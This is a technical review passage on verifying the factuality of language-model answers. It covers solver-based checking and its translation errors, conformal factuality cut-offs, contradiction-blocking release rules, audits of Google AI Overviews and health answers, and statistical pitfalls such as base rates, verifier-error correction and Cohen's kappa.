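Suppose the evidence shows that inflation fell from 6.2% to 3.4%, and the claim is that it "fell by more than three points". The claim is false because the drop was 2.8 points. But if a model translates it as "fell by more than 3%", the solver proves the mistranslated claim, since the relative drop was about 45%. Kekatos and colleagues call such a result a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than no certificate, because it survives scrutiny that a prediction without a certificate would not.

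Mistranslation can also create false contradictions. In An and colleagues' test of an airline policy, one rule barred refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but a later section made an exception for passengers refused boarding. The translation turned both into strict rules, so the system returned "Impossible" for a correct answer about the exception. VeriFin made a similar mistake when it checked a correct answer about fiscal 2025 against figures for 2026.

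One way to catch translation errors is to translate the text several times and accept only translations that agree. Requiring three models to agree reduced Amazon's wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also reduced correct approvals from 317 to 169. This check offers little protection when all three models make the same mistake.

Some systems translate the formula back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original sentence. *FOL-Proof* (2026) instead tests whether the formula is equivalent to an accepted reading of the sentence. It reports mismatches separately from cases it couldn't fully analyse.

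Human review can help when an organisation uses the same rules many times. An and colleagues spent several hours correcting the airline policy. On 62 test cases, correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 and wrong ones fell from two to none, although the reviewers had seen some of the cases while making corrections.

A checker should also treat a failed translation as missing information. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a method that breaks an argument into steps and tries to prove each one. The method leaves out any step that it can't translate or prove, and doesn't count the failure as evidence against the conclusion.

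Kekatos and colleagues found a study that measured translation errors in legal reasoning but no equivalent for fact-checking, so it is still unclear how often these errors affect fact-checking. They recommend reporting translation errors separately from the accuracy of the final verdicts. Until such figures exist, solvers are a safer choice for numbers, dates and eligibility rules than for open-ended prose, which has more possible readings.

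### When a proved claim still misleads

A claim can follow from accurate evidence and still leave the reader with a false belief. The statement "Inflation fell by more than two points" is true of the invented series, but some readers will conclude that prices fell. With inflation at 3.4%, prices were still higher than a year earlier. Kekatos and colleagues cite this objection from Chan and colleagues and accept it as a limit on formal methods. Logic tests what a sentence says, so it can miss false beliefs that readers infer from it.

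They reply that the objection is weaker for arithmetic claims, where readers have less room to infer something extra. The inflation example shows that readers can still do so. A checker could test the likely inference, "Prices are lower than a year ago", as a separate claim, and the solver would find it contradicted, but a person or a language model would first have to identify that inference.

Searching for a favourable reading can make the problem worse. The solver found that inflation fell by more than three points from January to September, although the quarterly figures show a smaller fall. If the checker approves a claim because it is true on one reading, it will also approve claims that are true only for carefully chosen dates. It should show the reader which dates it used, or require the claim to hold on every reasonable reading.

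## Limiting the rate of unsupported claims statistically

Most prose is too imprecise for a solver to check, so a checker usually has to rely on a verifier's scores, some of which are wrong. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proposes conformal factuality, a method that uses labelled answers to find a cut-off for the scores, then deletes every claim that scores below it. The builder chooses the probability, such as 90%, that everything left in an answer is supported.

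### Finding the cut-off

The builder first collects a calibration set of answers from the system. Each answer is a list of claims, and each claim has a score and a label. Here is an invented answer about the Aldwick Maritime Museum:

| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| It opens on Sundays | 0.95 | Supported |
| It closes on Mondays | 0.90 | Supported |
| It has a café | 0.74 | Unsupported |
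| Children under twelve enter free | 0.61 | Supported |
| It opens at eight | 0.35 | Unsupported |

Suppose the system keeps only claims that score above the cut-off. The lowest cut-off that removes every unsupported claim in this answer is 0.74, the score of the claim about the café. This is the answer's required threshold. A cut-off this high also removes the supported claim about children. An answer with no unsupported claims has a required threshold of 0.

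With *n* calibration answers and an error level of *α*, the builder sorts the required thresholds from smallest to largest and uses the *k*th as the cut-off, where

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

The brackets mean "round up". For 99 answers and a 10% error level, *k* = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest required threshold.

This works because, if a new answer is like the other 99, its required threshold is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places when all the thresholds are sorted. The cut-off leaves in an unsupported claim only if the new threshold lands in one of the last ten places, which has a probability of 10%.

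Lower error levels need more labeled calibration answers, and a 1% level needs at least 99. With only 30 answers, *k* is 31, but there are only 30 thresholds to choose from, so the system would have to delete everything.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. GPT-4 answered from memory, and the best-performing score counted how often a claim recurred in five other answers to the same prompt. For biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers with no unsupported claims from about 25% to 80%. For questions from Google searches, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points.

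### What the guarantee covers

Mohri and Hashimoto prove the following:

If the calibration answers and a new answer are exchangeable, the probability that the filtered new answer contains no unsupported claims is at least 1 − *α*.

Answers are exchangeable if every ordering is equally likely, so that nothing distinguishes the new answer from the old ones. Answers to questions drawn at random from one source meet this condition. The condition fails if the builder calibrates on questions about opening hours but visitors then ask about refunds.

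The probability applies to whole answers, so an answer with 30 claims fails if even one is unsupported. A 90% probability doesn't mean that 90% of claims are supported. The probability is also an average over answers, so it doesn't give the chance that a particular answer is fully supported.

The average is also taken over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can produce a cut-off that is too low. With 99 independent answers in each set and a 10% error level, the true success rate has a standard deviation of about three percentage points across calibration sets.

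An empty answer contains no unsupported claims, so it counts as a success. The theorem therefore holds for any score, even random numbers, because the system can make up for a bad score by deleting nearly every claim. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also measures how many answers keep at least one claim and whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.

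The standard version treats contradicted claims like any other unsupported claims. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) extends the proof to any measure of error that is zero for an empty answer and never rises when the system removes a claim. The number of contradicted claims meets both conditions, so a builder who mainly wants to stop contradictions could count only those as errors. The system would then usually keep more of each answer.

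### Guarantees for particular groups of questions

An average can hide poor results for some questions. If 80% of questions are easy and the system succeeds on 95% of them, it reaches 90% overall even if it succeeds on only 70% of the rest.

Cherian and colleagues found that, with a single cut-off, the error rate in biographies GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of people with Wikipedia pages depended on how often people viewed the subject's page. They replaced the single cut-off with one that varies with features of the question. This brought the error rate close to the target at every level of popularity, but it deleted more claims about obscure people.

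They also propose changing the promised probability to suit the question. In one example, an answer about the shingles vaccine lost almost all its text at a 90% level but kept nearly all of it at 63%. The method calibrates these probabilities, so about 63% of answers given that figure should be free of unsupported claims. This could help a reader who sees the figure, but 63% is low for medical advice.

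Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) keep the error level fixed and calculate a separate cut-off for each group (*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*). They tested this on medical questions, grouped by the risk of false claims. With an 80% target, a single cut-off achieved 84% for the low-risk group but only 73% for the high-risk group, while their method achieved 79% and 80%. Their method also kept 71% of claims, compared with 6% for the single cut-off, though much of that gain probably came from better scores, which combined the judgements of three large models.

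Each group needs its own calibration answers, so ten separate groups with a 1% error level would need at least 990 in total. Groups can also overlap, since a question can be about both children and drugs. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) covers guarantees for overlapping groups. But as Cherian and colleagues note, no useful method can guarantee the rate for every individual question without strong assumptions about the data.

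### Claims that depend on one another

Rubin-Toles and colleagues removed steps from math solutions, along with any steps that depended on them, and used conformal prediction to choose the cut-off. But they changed the definition of success to require that every remaining step follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the steps before it.

The guarantee therefore covers the remaining steps as a sequence. It assumes that GPT-4o's map of the dependencies is adequate, which the researchers can't rigorously enforce.

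### A test with several rounds of searching

Some questions need more than one search. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, a system first has to find the director's name. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested conformal factuality on systems that make up to three searches, each based on what the earlier ones found.

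Rehman and Yeh had Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini answer 60 questions each from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Each model then split its own answers into claims and labelled them. For each of the six combinations of model and dataset, Rehman and Yeh randomly divided the answers into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives the range across the six combinations.

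| Measure | No filter | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with no unsupported claims | 56–76% | 89–91% | 96–97% |
| Claims kept | 100% | 20–60% | 4–31% |
| Answers with at least one claim left | 100% | 32–78% | 10–51% |

The error rates were 9% to 11% for the 10% level and 3% to 4% for the 5% level. For comparison, the share of Llama's answers with no unsupported claims on HotpotQA, using a single search, rose from 62% to 96% at the 95% target, with 11% of its claims kept.

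The error rates are close to the targets, but they are weak evidence of how the method would perform in use, because random halves of the same 60 answers are exchangeable by design. With 30 calibration answers, the formula alone gives expected success rates of about 90.3% (28/31) and 96.8% (30/31). The more informative results are how much the filter deleted and how reliable the remaining answers were.

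The worst case was GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions. At the 95% target, about 903 of every 1,000 answers were empty, 61 contained only supported claims, and 36 still contained an unsupported one. So only about 63% of the non-empty answers were fully supported. Rehman and Yeh report 72%, apparently because they calculate the figure for each split and then average the results.

A month later, in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), Rehman and Yeh ran a similar test in which the model decides for itself whether to search again. They used Llama 3.1 8B again and a newer model, GPT-6 Luna. Here are the results for the two OpenAI models at the 95% target:

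| Model | Dataset | Answers with at least one claim left | Claims kept | Remaining answers that are fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | HotpotQA | 10.8% | 5.2% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Natural Questions | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | TriviaQA | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | 36.5% | 23.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |
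| GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 51.2% | 43.2% | 95.6% |

GPT-6 Luna did better on every measure, but the search method and the model that labelled the claims also changed, so the writing model may not account for all of the improvement. Even with GPT-6 Luna, the filter removed every claim from about half of the answers on the easiest dataset and five out of six on the hardest. Without a filter, 65% of GPT-6 Luna's answers to Natural Questions were fully supported.

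### Can a similarity score recognise a contradiction?

In the September study, the score for a claim *c* in answer to a question *x* is

score(*c*) = max<sub>*d*</sub> [similarity(*x*, *d*) × similarity(*c*, *d*)]

where *d* ranges over the retrieved passages, and negative values count as 0. A claim scores highly if some passage is close in meaning to both the question and the claim.

Like the similarity search that Banerjee and Usbeck tested, this score can't reliably distinguish passages that support a claim from passages that contradict it. Suppose the claim is that adults pay £12 on weekdays, and a passage gives the price as £9. If the passage's similarity is 0.8 to the question and 0.9 to the claim, the score is 0.72. A passage that gives the price as £12 might score only slightly higher. The October study uses the same kind of score, except that it compares passages from later searches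 with the query that found them.

A similarity score can still detect claims that no passage addresses, which may be why it worked fairly well on TriviaQA. But on Natural Questions, raising the target from 85% to 95% lowered the supported share of GPT-4o-mini's remaining claims from 88.6% to 82.1%, so the highest-scoring claims were supported less often than those just below them. Neither study reports contradicted claims separately, so it is unclear how many of these errors were contradictions.

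An entailment classifier is better suited to scoring claims because it is trained to tell the two relations apart. Chen and colleagues found that a small entailment model matched or beat larger language models at scoring claims for conformal factuality, with less than a hundredth of the computation. One score that Bouchard and colleagues define is 1 minus the probability of contradiction. This score is high for claims that a passage doesn't mention, so it suits a builder who wants to limit contradictions but not one who wants to limit all unsupported claims.

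### When the questions, the model or the labels change

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when calibration answers differ from new ones. They calibrated on 50 answers from GPT-4 and then filtered answers from the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The share of answers with no false claims sometimes fell below the target, with the largest drop on math problems. Some entailment scores kept this share above the target, but not for every model, and only by deleting many more true claims.

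In another test, between 10% and 50% of the true claims in new answers were replaced with plausible false ones. Success rates dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought the rate back to the target but left many more answers empty. Adding too few left the rate well below the target, and a builder can't know in advance how many false claims to expect.

Noh and colleagues calibrated their method on easier medical questions and tested it on harder ones. With a 90% target, it achieved only 82% to 88%, depending on the group. They resampled the calibration set to look more like the new questions, using features that need no new labels, such as answer length. This raised the rates to between 89% and 94%, but in one group the share of claims kept fell from 55% to 27%. With an 80% target, two of the three groups still fell short after the correction.

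The model's settings can change too. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines changes in temperature, which controls how random the output is, and in the numerical precision of the model's weights. If a builder changes either one after calibration, the new answers are no longer exchangeable with the calibration answers, and the builder should calibrate again.

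Errors in the labels can make the cut-off too strict or too loose. *IntroConformal* (2026) tests a related method on descriptions of images. Randomly flipping 15% of the calibration labels lowered the error rate from 5.4% to below 0.1%, well under the 10% limit, but raised the share of cases in which the system gave no answer from 25% to 77%. Random flips mark some high-scoring supported claims as unsupported, which pushes the cut-off up.

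Labelling errors are more dangerous when they are consistently in one direction. If a labeller accepts any claim that resembles the source, some contradicted claims will count as supported and the cut-off will be too low. *IntroConformal* mentions this risk but doesn't test it. The risk also applies to both of Rehman and Yeh's studies, because a model that misreads a passage when it writes an answer may misread it again when it labels the claims.

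### Why the labels must come from outside

A confidence score is calibrated if 90% of the claims that score 0.9 are correct, and likewise for every other score. Koomullil conjectures that no system can prove that its own scores are calibrated without labelled examples from outside or an assumption about how its data relate to the truth.

A checker cannot prove that its scores are accurate from its inputs and outputs alone. Suppose it gives 1,000 claims a score of 0.9. The inputs and scores could be the same whether 900 of those claims are correct or only 600. Any proof of accuracy the checker could construct in the first case would also be available in the second, where its conclusion would be false.

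Koomullil leaves this as a conjecture because a rigorous version still has to be worked out. The conjecture assumes that the system has no access to the truth, so it doesn't rule out every kind of self-checking. For example, if a claim is the sum of two published figures, a program can itself add them and label the claim.

Conformal factuality avoids the need for calibrated scores by using labels and assuming exchangeability, but it doesn't prove that the scores are calibrated. Its guarantee covers only the filtered answers and relies on the labeller's judgments of them.

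### Compared with blocking every detected contradiction

With a refutation limit of 0, Koomullil's release rule gives a guarantee about each released answer, but the guarantee covers only the recorded statuses. Conformal factuality limits the average rate at which real errors remain, including those the verifier misses, but does not give a guarantee for each answer.

| | Conformal cut-off | Blocking every detected contradiction |
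|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The share of answers with an unsupported claim | Recorded contradictions in each answer |
| Errors the verifier misses | The calibration labels reveal them, so the cut-off allows for them | They reach the reader |
| New kinds of question | The error rate may exceed the limit | The rule still applies, but the verifier may miss more |
| Need for labels | To set the cut-off | To measure how many contradictions the verifier misses |

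With a 10% error level, about 100 of every 1,000 filtered answers could contain an unsupported claim without breaking the guarantee. The cut-off can also keep a claim that the verifier marked as contested. For example, the claim that the museum opens on Sundays had a support score of 0.96 and a refutation score of 0.90. A cut-off of 0.80 on the support score would keep the claim, but the release rule would block the answer.

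An auditor can recompute either decision from stored records. Kekatos and colleagues include conformal prediction as a borderline formal method because it produces something a second party can check. But an auditor can't tell from the records whether future questions will resemble the calibration set.

A builder who uses both methods should first have the system block answers with detected contradictions, then calibrate the cut-off only on the answers that pass. If the calibration set included the blocked answers as empty ones, they would count as successes and lower the cut-off, so more unsupported claims would reach readers.

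## Testing a checker and auditing a live system

How well a checker protects readers depends on how many contradictions it misses and how many sound answers it blocks. To measure both, a builder can plant contradictions in some answers, leave others unchanged and run the checker on all of them. Auditing a deployed system is harder because nobody knows in advance which of its claims are wrong.

### The HotpotQA experiment

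Koomullil tested the release rule on HotpotQA, whose questions usually need facts from more than one passage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the paragraphs that HotpotQA marks as the right evidence to write answers of one to three sentences. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite split the answers into claims, and GPT-5 scored each claim against the combined text of the passages.

For 300 questions, a model altered one claim in the answer by negating it or changing a detail. Koomullil kept the 264 answers for which at least two of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the sources contradicted the altered claim. Another 225 answers stayed as Claude wrote them, and removing the 22 in which Claude had declined to answer left 203.

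The experiment compared the rule with three simpler methods. A similarity check blocks answers according to their cosine similarity to the closest passage. A self-consistency check generates one or five samples from the model and blocks the answer if their claims disagree. A plain contradiction detector ignores support and blocks an answer if any claim's refutation score, multiplied by its weight, is at least 0.5.

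| Method | Altered answers blocked | Unaltered answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Release rule, 50% minimum support | 100% | 6.4% |
| Release rule, 90% minimum support | 100% | 22.7% |
| Plain contradiction detector | 97.7% | 4.4% |
| Cosine similarity, threshold 0.85 | 99.2% | 23.2% |
| Cosine similarity, threshold 0.90 | 100% | 26.6% |
| Self-consistency, one sample | 29.5% | 35.0% |
| Self-consistency, five samples | 29.2% | 26.1% |

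With 50% minimum support, the rule caught all 264 altered answers and blocked 13 of the 203 unaltered ones. Some of those 13 blocks may have been correct, since Claude could have made mistakes in the unaltered answers.

Joining the passages greatly reduced false blocks. When GPT-5 scored each passage separately and the checker kept the highest scores, the false-block rate rose from 6.4% to 35.0%, while the catch rate stayed at 100%. That is more than a fivefold increase, although Koomullil describes it as a factor of about 2.3. The extra blocks came from claims that combined facts from several passages. No single passage supported these claims, so the checker counted them as unknown, which pulled answers below the minimum support.

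This result doesn't settle the choice between joint and separate scoring, because the experiment wasn't designed to include sources that disagree. It also didn't test a combination of the two methods.

### How far to trust the result

The 6.4% comes from the most favourable of the settings tested. Koomullil's main results table lists 90% minimum support as the registered setting (the one chosen in advance), with a false-block rate of 22.7%, but a later table lists 50% as the registered setting. The rule caught every altered answer at every setting, so raising the minimum support in this test only added false blocks.

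The plain contradiction detector also did nearly as well as the release rule. It missed six altered answers and blocked nine unaltered ones, while the release rule missed none and blocked 13. The difference in false blocks is small enough to be due to chance. The detector apparently recognised the altered claim in all 264 cases, so the six misses may come from its use of weights, not from the verifier. Most of the success therefore seems to come from GPT-5's ability to recognise contradictions, with the four statuses and the support requirement adding little.

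Koomullil registered six hypotheses for the final run, and all six passed. Most of the hypotheses had failed in an early version, and three of the final six had been changed after earlier runs. One originally required the rule to beat the similarity check by 60 percentage points, which is impossible when both catch 100%. Another predicted that the similarity check would never catch more than 30%. The third set a minimum for an agreement statistic that becomes unreliable when judges nearly always agree. The changes are sensible and openly documented, but passing a hypothesis written after seeing earlier results is weaker evidence than passing the original.

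The choice of test items also favoured the checker. GPT-5 was both the verifier and one of the three judges that decided which altered answers to keep. If GPT-5 failed to recognise an alteration, both other judges had to vote for it to stay in the test. If all 36 rejected answers contained real contradictions and the checker would have missed them all, its catch rate would have been 88% (264 out of 300). The true figure is probably much closer to 100%, because many of the rejected alterations may not have contradicted anything. A panel without GPT-5 would have avoided the problem.

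Even with a fair selection, finding no misses in 264 cases can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 1.1% at the usual 95% confidence level. A checker with that miss rate would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 264 contradictions (0.989²⁶⁴).

The inequality in Koomullil's description of the similarity check is probably reversed. Koomullil describes the check as blocking an answer when the similarity is at or above the threshold. But the share of blocked answers rises with the threshold and reaches 100% at 1.00, as it would if the check blocked answers below the threshold.

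On that reading, the check blocked 43% of the altered answers and only 1% of the unaltered ones at a threshold of 0.50. This gap is surprisingly large, because changing one fact usually has little effect on an embedding, as Banerjee and Usbeck found with Wikipedia edits. It suggests that the altered answers also differed in some other way, such as length or phrasing, which could have made them easier to detect than a model's own mistakes.

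The poor results for self-consistency are weak evidence of how well the method works, because it looks for signs that the model is unsure of its answer, and these errors came from an edit rather than from the model's uncertainty.

Finally, the answers were short, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in longer ones, where a single contradiction can fit within the 5% refutation limit.

### Planted errors and natural ones

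In *Mycelium*, a study of benchmarks for detecting unsupported output, Belikova and Rykov (2026) distinguish between errors that arise naturally, errors that researchers provoke by arranging the conditions, and errors that researchers construct. They treat a score as a measurement of both the detector and the benchmark, so a high score on constructed errors doesn't show that the detector will do as well on natural ones.

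Detectors trained on planted errors sometimes transfer to real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of false statements in scientific peer reviews, trained a detector on errors that a language model had planted in reviews for one conference, then ran it on 1,161 real reviews for another. The detector caught all 20 genuine errors that annotators had found in these reviews, but its false-positive rate was 22.1%. With only 20 errors, the perfect score is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 14%.

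Natural errors can also be messier than planted ones. *OptArgus* (2026) presents a system for finding mistakes in optimisation models written by AI, and uses separate sets of clean examples, planted errors and natural errors. For the natural set, 13 AI models each attempted the same 484 problems, and experts labelled all 6,292 results. Many contained several overlapping mistakes, whereas each planted example had only one. A detector built to find a single changed detail may be less useful when an answer contains several mistakes.

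The way matches are counted can also change the score. Belikova and Rykov used a dataset in which several people had marked which words in each answer were wrong, and compared each person's marks with the words that most of the others had marked. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.29 when only identical boundaries counted and 0.65 when partly overlapping text earned partial credit. A builder who wants to highlight contradicted words for readers should therefore decide how exact the highlights need to be before comparing detectors.

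### An audit of Google's AI Overviews

Google places AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above its ordinary search results. An overview usually cites several web pages, so an auditor can compare its claims with those pages. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) audited overviews this way in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They submitted 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an overview.

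The language model Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning split the overviews into claims and checked each claim against the text of all the pages that the overview cited. This gave 98,020 verdicts with five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support the claim only loosely | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m., a time one page gives for the 2025 ceremony | 4.4% |
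| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | The film *Good Grief* is from 2024, but one page says 2023 and another says 2024 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | Artemis II orbits the Moon, but a page says it loops around without entering orbit | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page addresses the claim | Coachella tickets are on sale at AXS, which none of the pages mentions | 7.0% |

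"Ambiguous", "Incorrect" and "Omitted" correspond roughly to contested, contradicted and unknown. Together they make up 11.0% of the claims. Xu and colleagues call all of these "inconsistent", but only 4.1% had evidence against them.

The 2,609 contradicted claims amount to about one for every three overviews, although a single overview may contain several. In 41.9% of the overviews, every claim was clear or vague, and in 0.9% no claim was either. A reader who sees only the overview cannot tell that one of its sources contradicts it.

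A strict verifier would label the claim about the Oscars unsupported rather than "vague", because the page gave the finishing time of the previous year's ceremony, which doesn't establish when the 2026 ceremony would end. If the verifier treated every vague claim this way, the share of unsupported claims would rise from 11.0% to 15.4%.

The figures also cover only searches that were trending in the United States, about half of which were about sport. The quality of overviews may be different for searches about an obscure medical condition or an old tax rule.

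### What the human checks covered

Xu and colleagues had two annotators check the claims that the splitter extracted from 100 overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, a precision of 98.3%. However, the splitter left out 273 facts, for a recall of 83.2%, and it missed at least one fact in 62 of the overviews. The 2.7% contradiction rate therefore doesn't cover roughly one fact in six, and the rate among those missing facts could be higher or lower.

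To check Grok's verdicts, the annotators relabelled 100 claims, 20 with each label. Their labels matched Grok's on 98. Grok was too generous in both errors, one a "clear" verdict and the other a "vague" one. Since most claims in the audit were "clear", Xu and colleagues also weighted the accuracy by how common each label was, which gave 95.6%.

This check is good at revealing false alarms. The annotators agreed with all 20 "incorrect" verdicts, so most of the reported contradictions are probably real. But the check can't establish how many contradictions Grok missed. Those would be among the 87,204 claims labelled clear or vague, and the annotators examined only 40 of them. If 3% of these claims were missed contradictions, that would add 2,616 and double the contradiction rate. A sample of 40 would have about a 30% chance of containing none of them (0.97⁴⁰).

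The annotators also read only the pages that Grok had matched to each claim. If Grok didn't match a claim to a cited page that contradicted it, the annotators wouldn't have seen that page.

### Pages the audit couldn't read

The crawler skipped YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and other social media sites, which supplied 14.2% of the citations. If an overview takes a player's injury update from a team's Facebook post and no other cited page mentions the injury, the audit labels the claim "omitted", even though the post may support it.

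Of the omitted claims, 61.8% came from overviews that cited at least one such site. If the skipped pages supported all of these claims, the omitted share would fall from 7.0% to about 2.7%. That is an extreme assumption, since an overview may cite a video for one claim and leave another unsupported.

Xu and colleagues apply the same assumption to the "incorrect" claims and estimate that the total inconsistent share could fall from 11.0% to 5.3%. That estimate is too low under their own definitions. If a skipped page supports a claim that another cited page contradicts, the sources conflict, so the label should change from "incorrect" to "ambiguous". Removing only the omitted claims lowers the total to about 6.7%. The skipped pages could also contradict claims that the audit marked as clear.

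Pages that change frequently cause another problem. Only 48.2% of the claims in the climate category were consistent with their sources, mainly because many of the searches were about the weather. The crawler sometimes saved a forecast page hours or days after Google had written the overview, so a temperature that was right in the morning could look like a contradiction. In these cases, the verifier may have correctly compared the claim with a later version of the page than the one Google used.

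Pages that change raise the measured contradiction rate of 2.7%, while missing facts and overlooked contradictions lower it, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

### A health audit with very different results

In September 2026, researchers at Northwestern University sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health questions. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) report in *Does the Citation Matter?* that 47.1% of the cited statements they could check had support. Correcting for the verifier's errors raised the estimate to 56.7%. In the earlier audit, 89.0% of all claims and 94.8% of health claims were consistent with their sources.

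Several differences in method could explain part of the gap:

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches, 74 of which produced health overviews | Long health questions, with a median of 31 words |
| Unit | One factual claim | A paragraph or bullet, which passes if at least half of its factual sentences have support |
| Evidence | Every page cited in the overview | Only the pages cited for that statement |
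| Unreadable pages | The claim may count as omitted | The statement is set aside unless a readable page supports it |
| Verifier | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi, a small open classifier |

The choice of evidence probably matters most when a citation is in the wrong place. If a page cited in the third paragraph supports a claim in the first, the claim passes the general audit but fails the health audit. HallOumi also processed long pages in overlapping pieces and checked each one separately for support. Like separate scoring in the HotpotQA experiment, this can reject a claim that combines facts from different places.

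The health audit has only two verdicts, so it gives no contradiction rate. For example, one overview included advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head. None of the cited pages gave that advice, but they may not have addressed the question. Another 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation, which the verifier didn't check.

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by doctors. The scores for accuracy and completeness barely correlated with the share of supported statements (0.01), and overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. For 2,065 questions, doctors had listed specific false or harmful statements to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews contained at least one. A high support rate is therefore a poor substitute for medical review.

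### Correcting for the verifier's errors

The correction in the health audit uses a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Let *p* be the share of statements that the verifier marks as supported and *t* the share that really are. Let *a* be the chance that it accepts a supported statement and *b* the chance that it accepts an unsupported one. Then:

*p* = *a* × *t* + *b* × (1 − *t*)

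Solving for *t* gives:

*t* = (*p* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

To estimate *a* and *b*, two people judged 100 statements. HallOumi accepted 51 of the 67 they considered supported (76.1%) and three of the 33 they considered unsupported (9.1%). The corrected rate is therefore (0.471 − 0.091) / (0.761 − 0.091), or 56.7%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same correction for language models used as judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it with a confidence interval, because the raw share is biased whenever the judge's mistakes don't cancel out. The health audit's interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, mostly because the researchers had so few human labels. Only one person judged each statement, so the audit doesn't show how often the two human judges would have agreed.

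The correction can make an estimate worse if *a* and *b* are wrong for the material. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a weak judge amplifies the problem because the formula divides by *a* − *b*. If a judge accepts 60% of supported statements and 40% of unsupported ones, the divisor is 0.2, and an error of one percentage point in *p* changes the result by five points. Using one set of labels to compare two systems can also create a false difference between them if the judge makes different mistakes on each system's answers.

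### Why most flags can be wrong

The base rate is the share of claims that really have the problem a checker looks for. Suppose 4.1% of claims have evidence against them, as the general audit of AI Overviews found. A checker catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. For 10,000 claims, the results would be about:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the claim | 390 | 20 | 410 |
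| No evidence against it | 480 | 9,110 | 9,590 |
| Total | 870 | 9,130 | 10,000 |

Only 390 of the 870 flags (45%) are correct. The checker rarely flags a sound claim by mistake, but there are more than 20 times as many sound claims as bad ones.

Tests with many planted errors hide this problem. In the HotpotQA experiment, 264 of the 467 answers (57%) contained a contradiction. At that base rate, 96% of the same checker's flags would be right, compared with only 16% at a base rate of 1%.

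Errors were so rare in the real reviews in *HalluPeer* that most flags were false alarms. If each of the 20 errors was in a different review, 1,141 reviews were sound. At a false-positive rate of 22.1%, about 252 of those would have been flagged, and only about 7% of all flags would have pointed to a real error. An editor might accept that for a small batch of reviews, but not for thousands of answers an hour.

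Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here. In the example, the checker classifies 95% of the claims correctly, while a program that never flags anything classifies 95.9% correctly.

The builder would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.45% for 90% of the flags to be right at the same catch rate. An easier option is to send every flagged claim to a second verifier. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first verifier's, about 94% of the claims that both flag will be real problems, but the overall catch rate will fall to 90%. Two verifiers often make the same mistakes, so the actual improvement will be smaller.

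When contradictions are rare, the correction formula is also sensitive to errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. The checker in the example flags 8.7% of the claims, and the formula recovers the true rate of 4.1%. If the checker's false-alarm rate rises to 8% on a new subject but the auditor still uses 5%, the checker will flag 11.6% of the claims and the formula will give 7.3%, nearly twice the true rate.

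### Agreement statistics near unanimity

Human labels are only useful if the people who assign them agree for good reasons. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept the same overall share of "yes" and "no" labels but assigned them at random. When almost every item gets the same label, expected agreement is very high, and κ can fall to zero even if the raters nearly always agree.

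For example, two raters in *BanTMedQA* (2026), which describes a set of medical questions in Bangla, each approved 95% of the question-and-answer pairs. If their decisions were independent, they would both approve 90.25% of the pairs (0.95²) and both reject 0.25% (0.05²), for an expected agreement of 90.5%. They actually agreed on 90.4%, so κ was −0.011.

An alternative, Gwet's AC1, calculates the expected agreement as 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, which gives a score of 0.894 for the same ratings. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) uses three reviewers' ratings of 57 medical trials to illustrate the advantages of AC1 when one label dominates.

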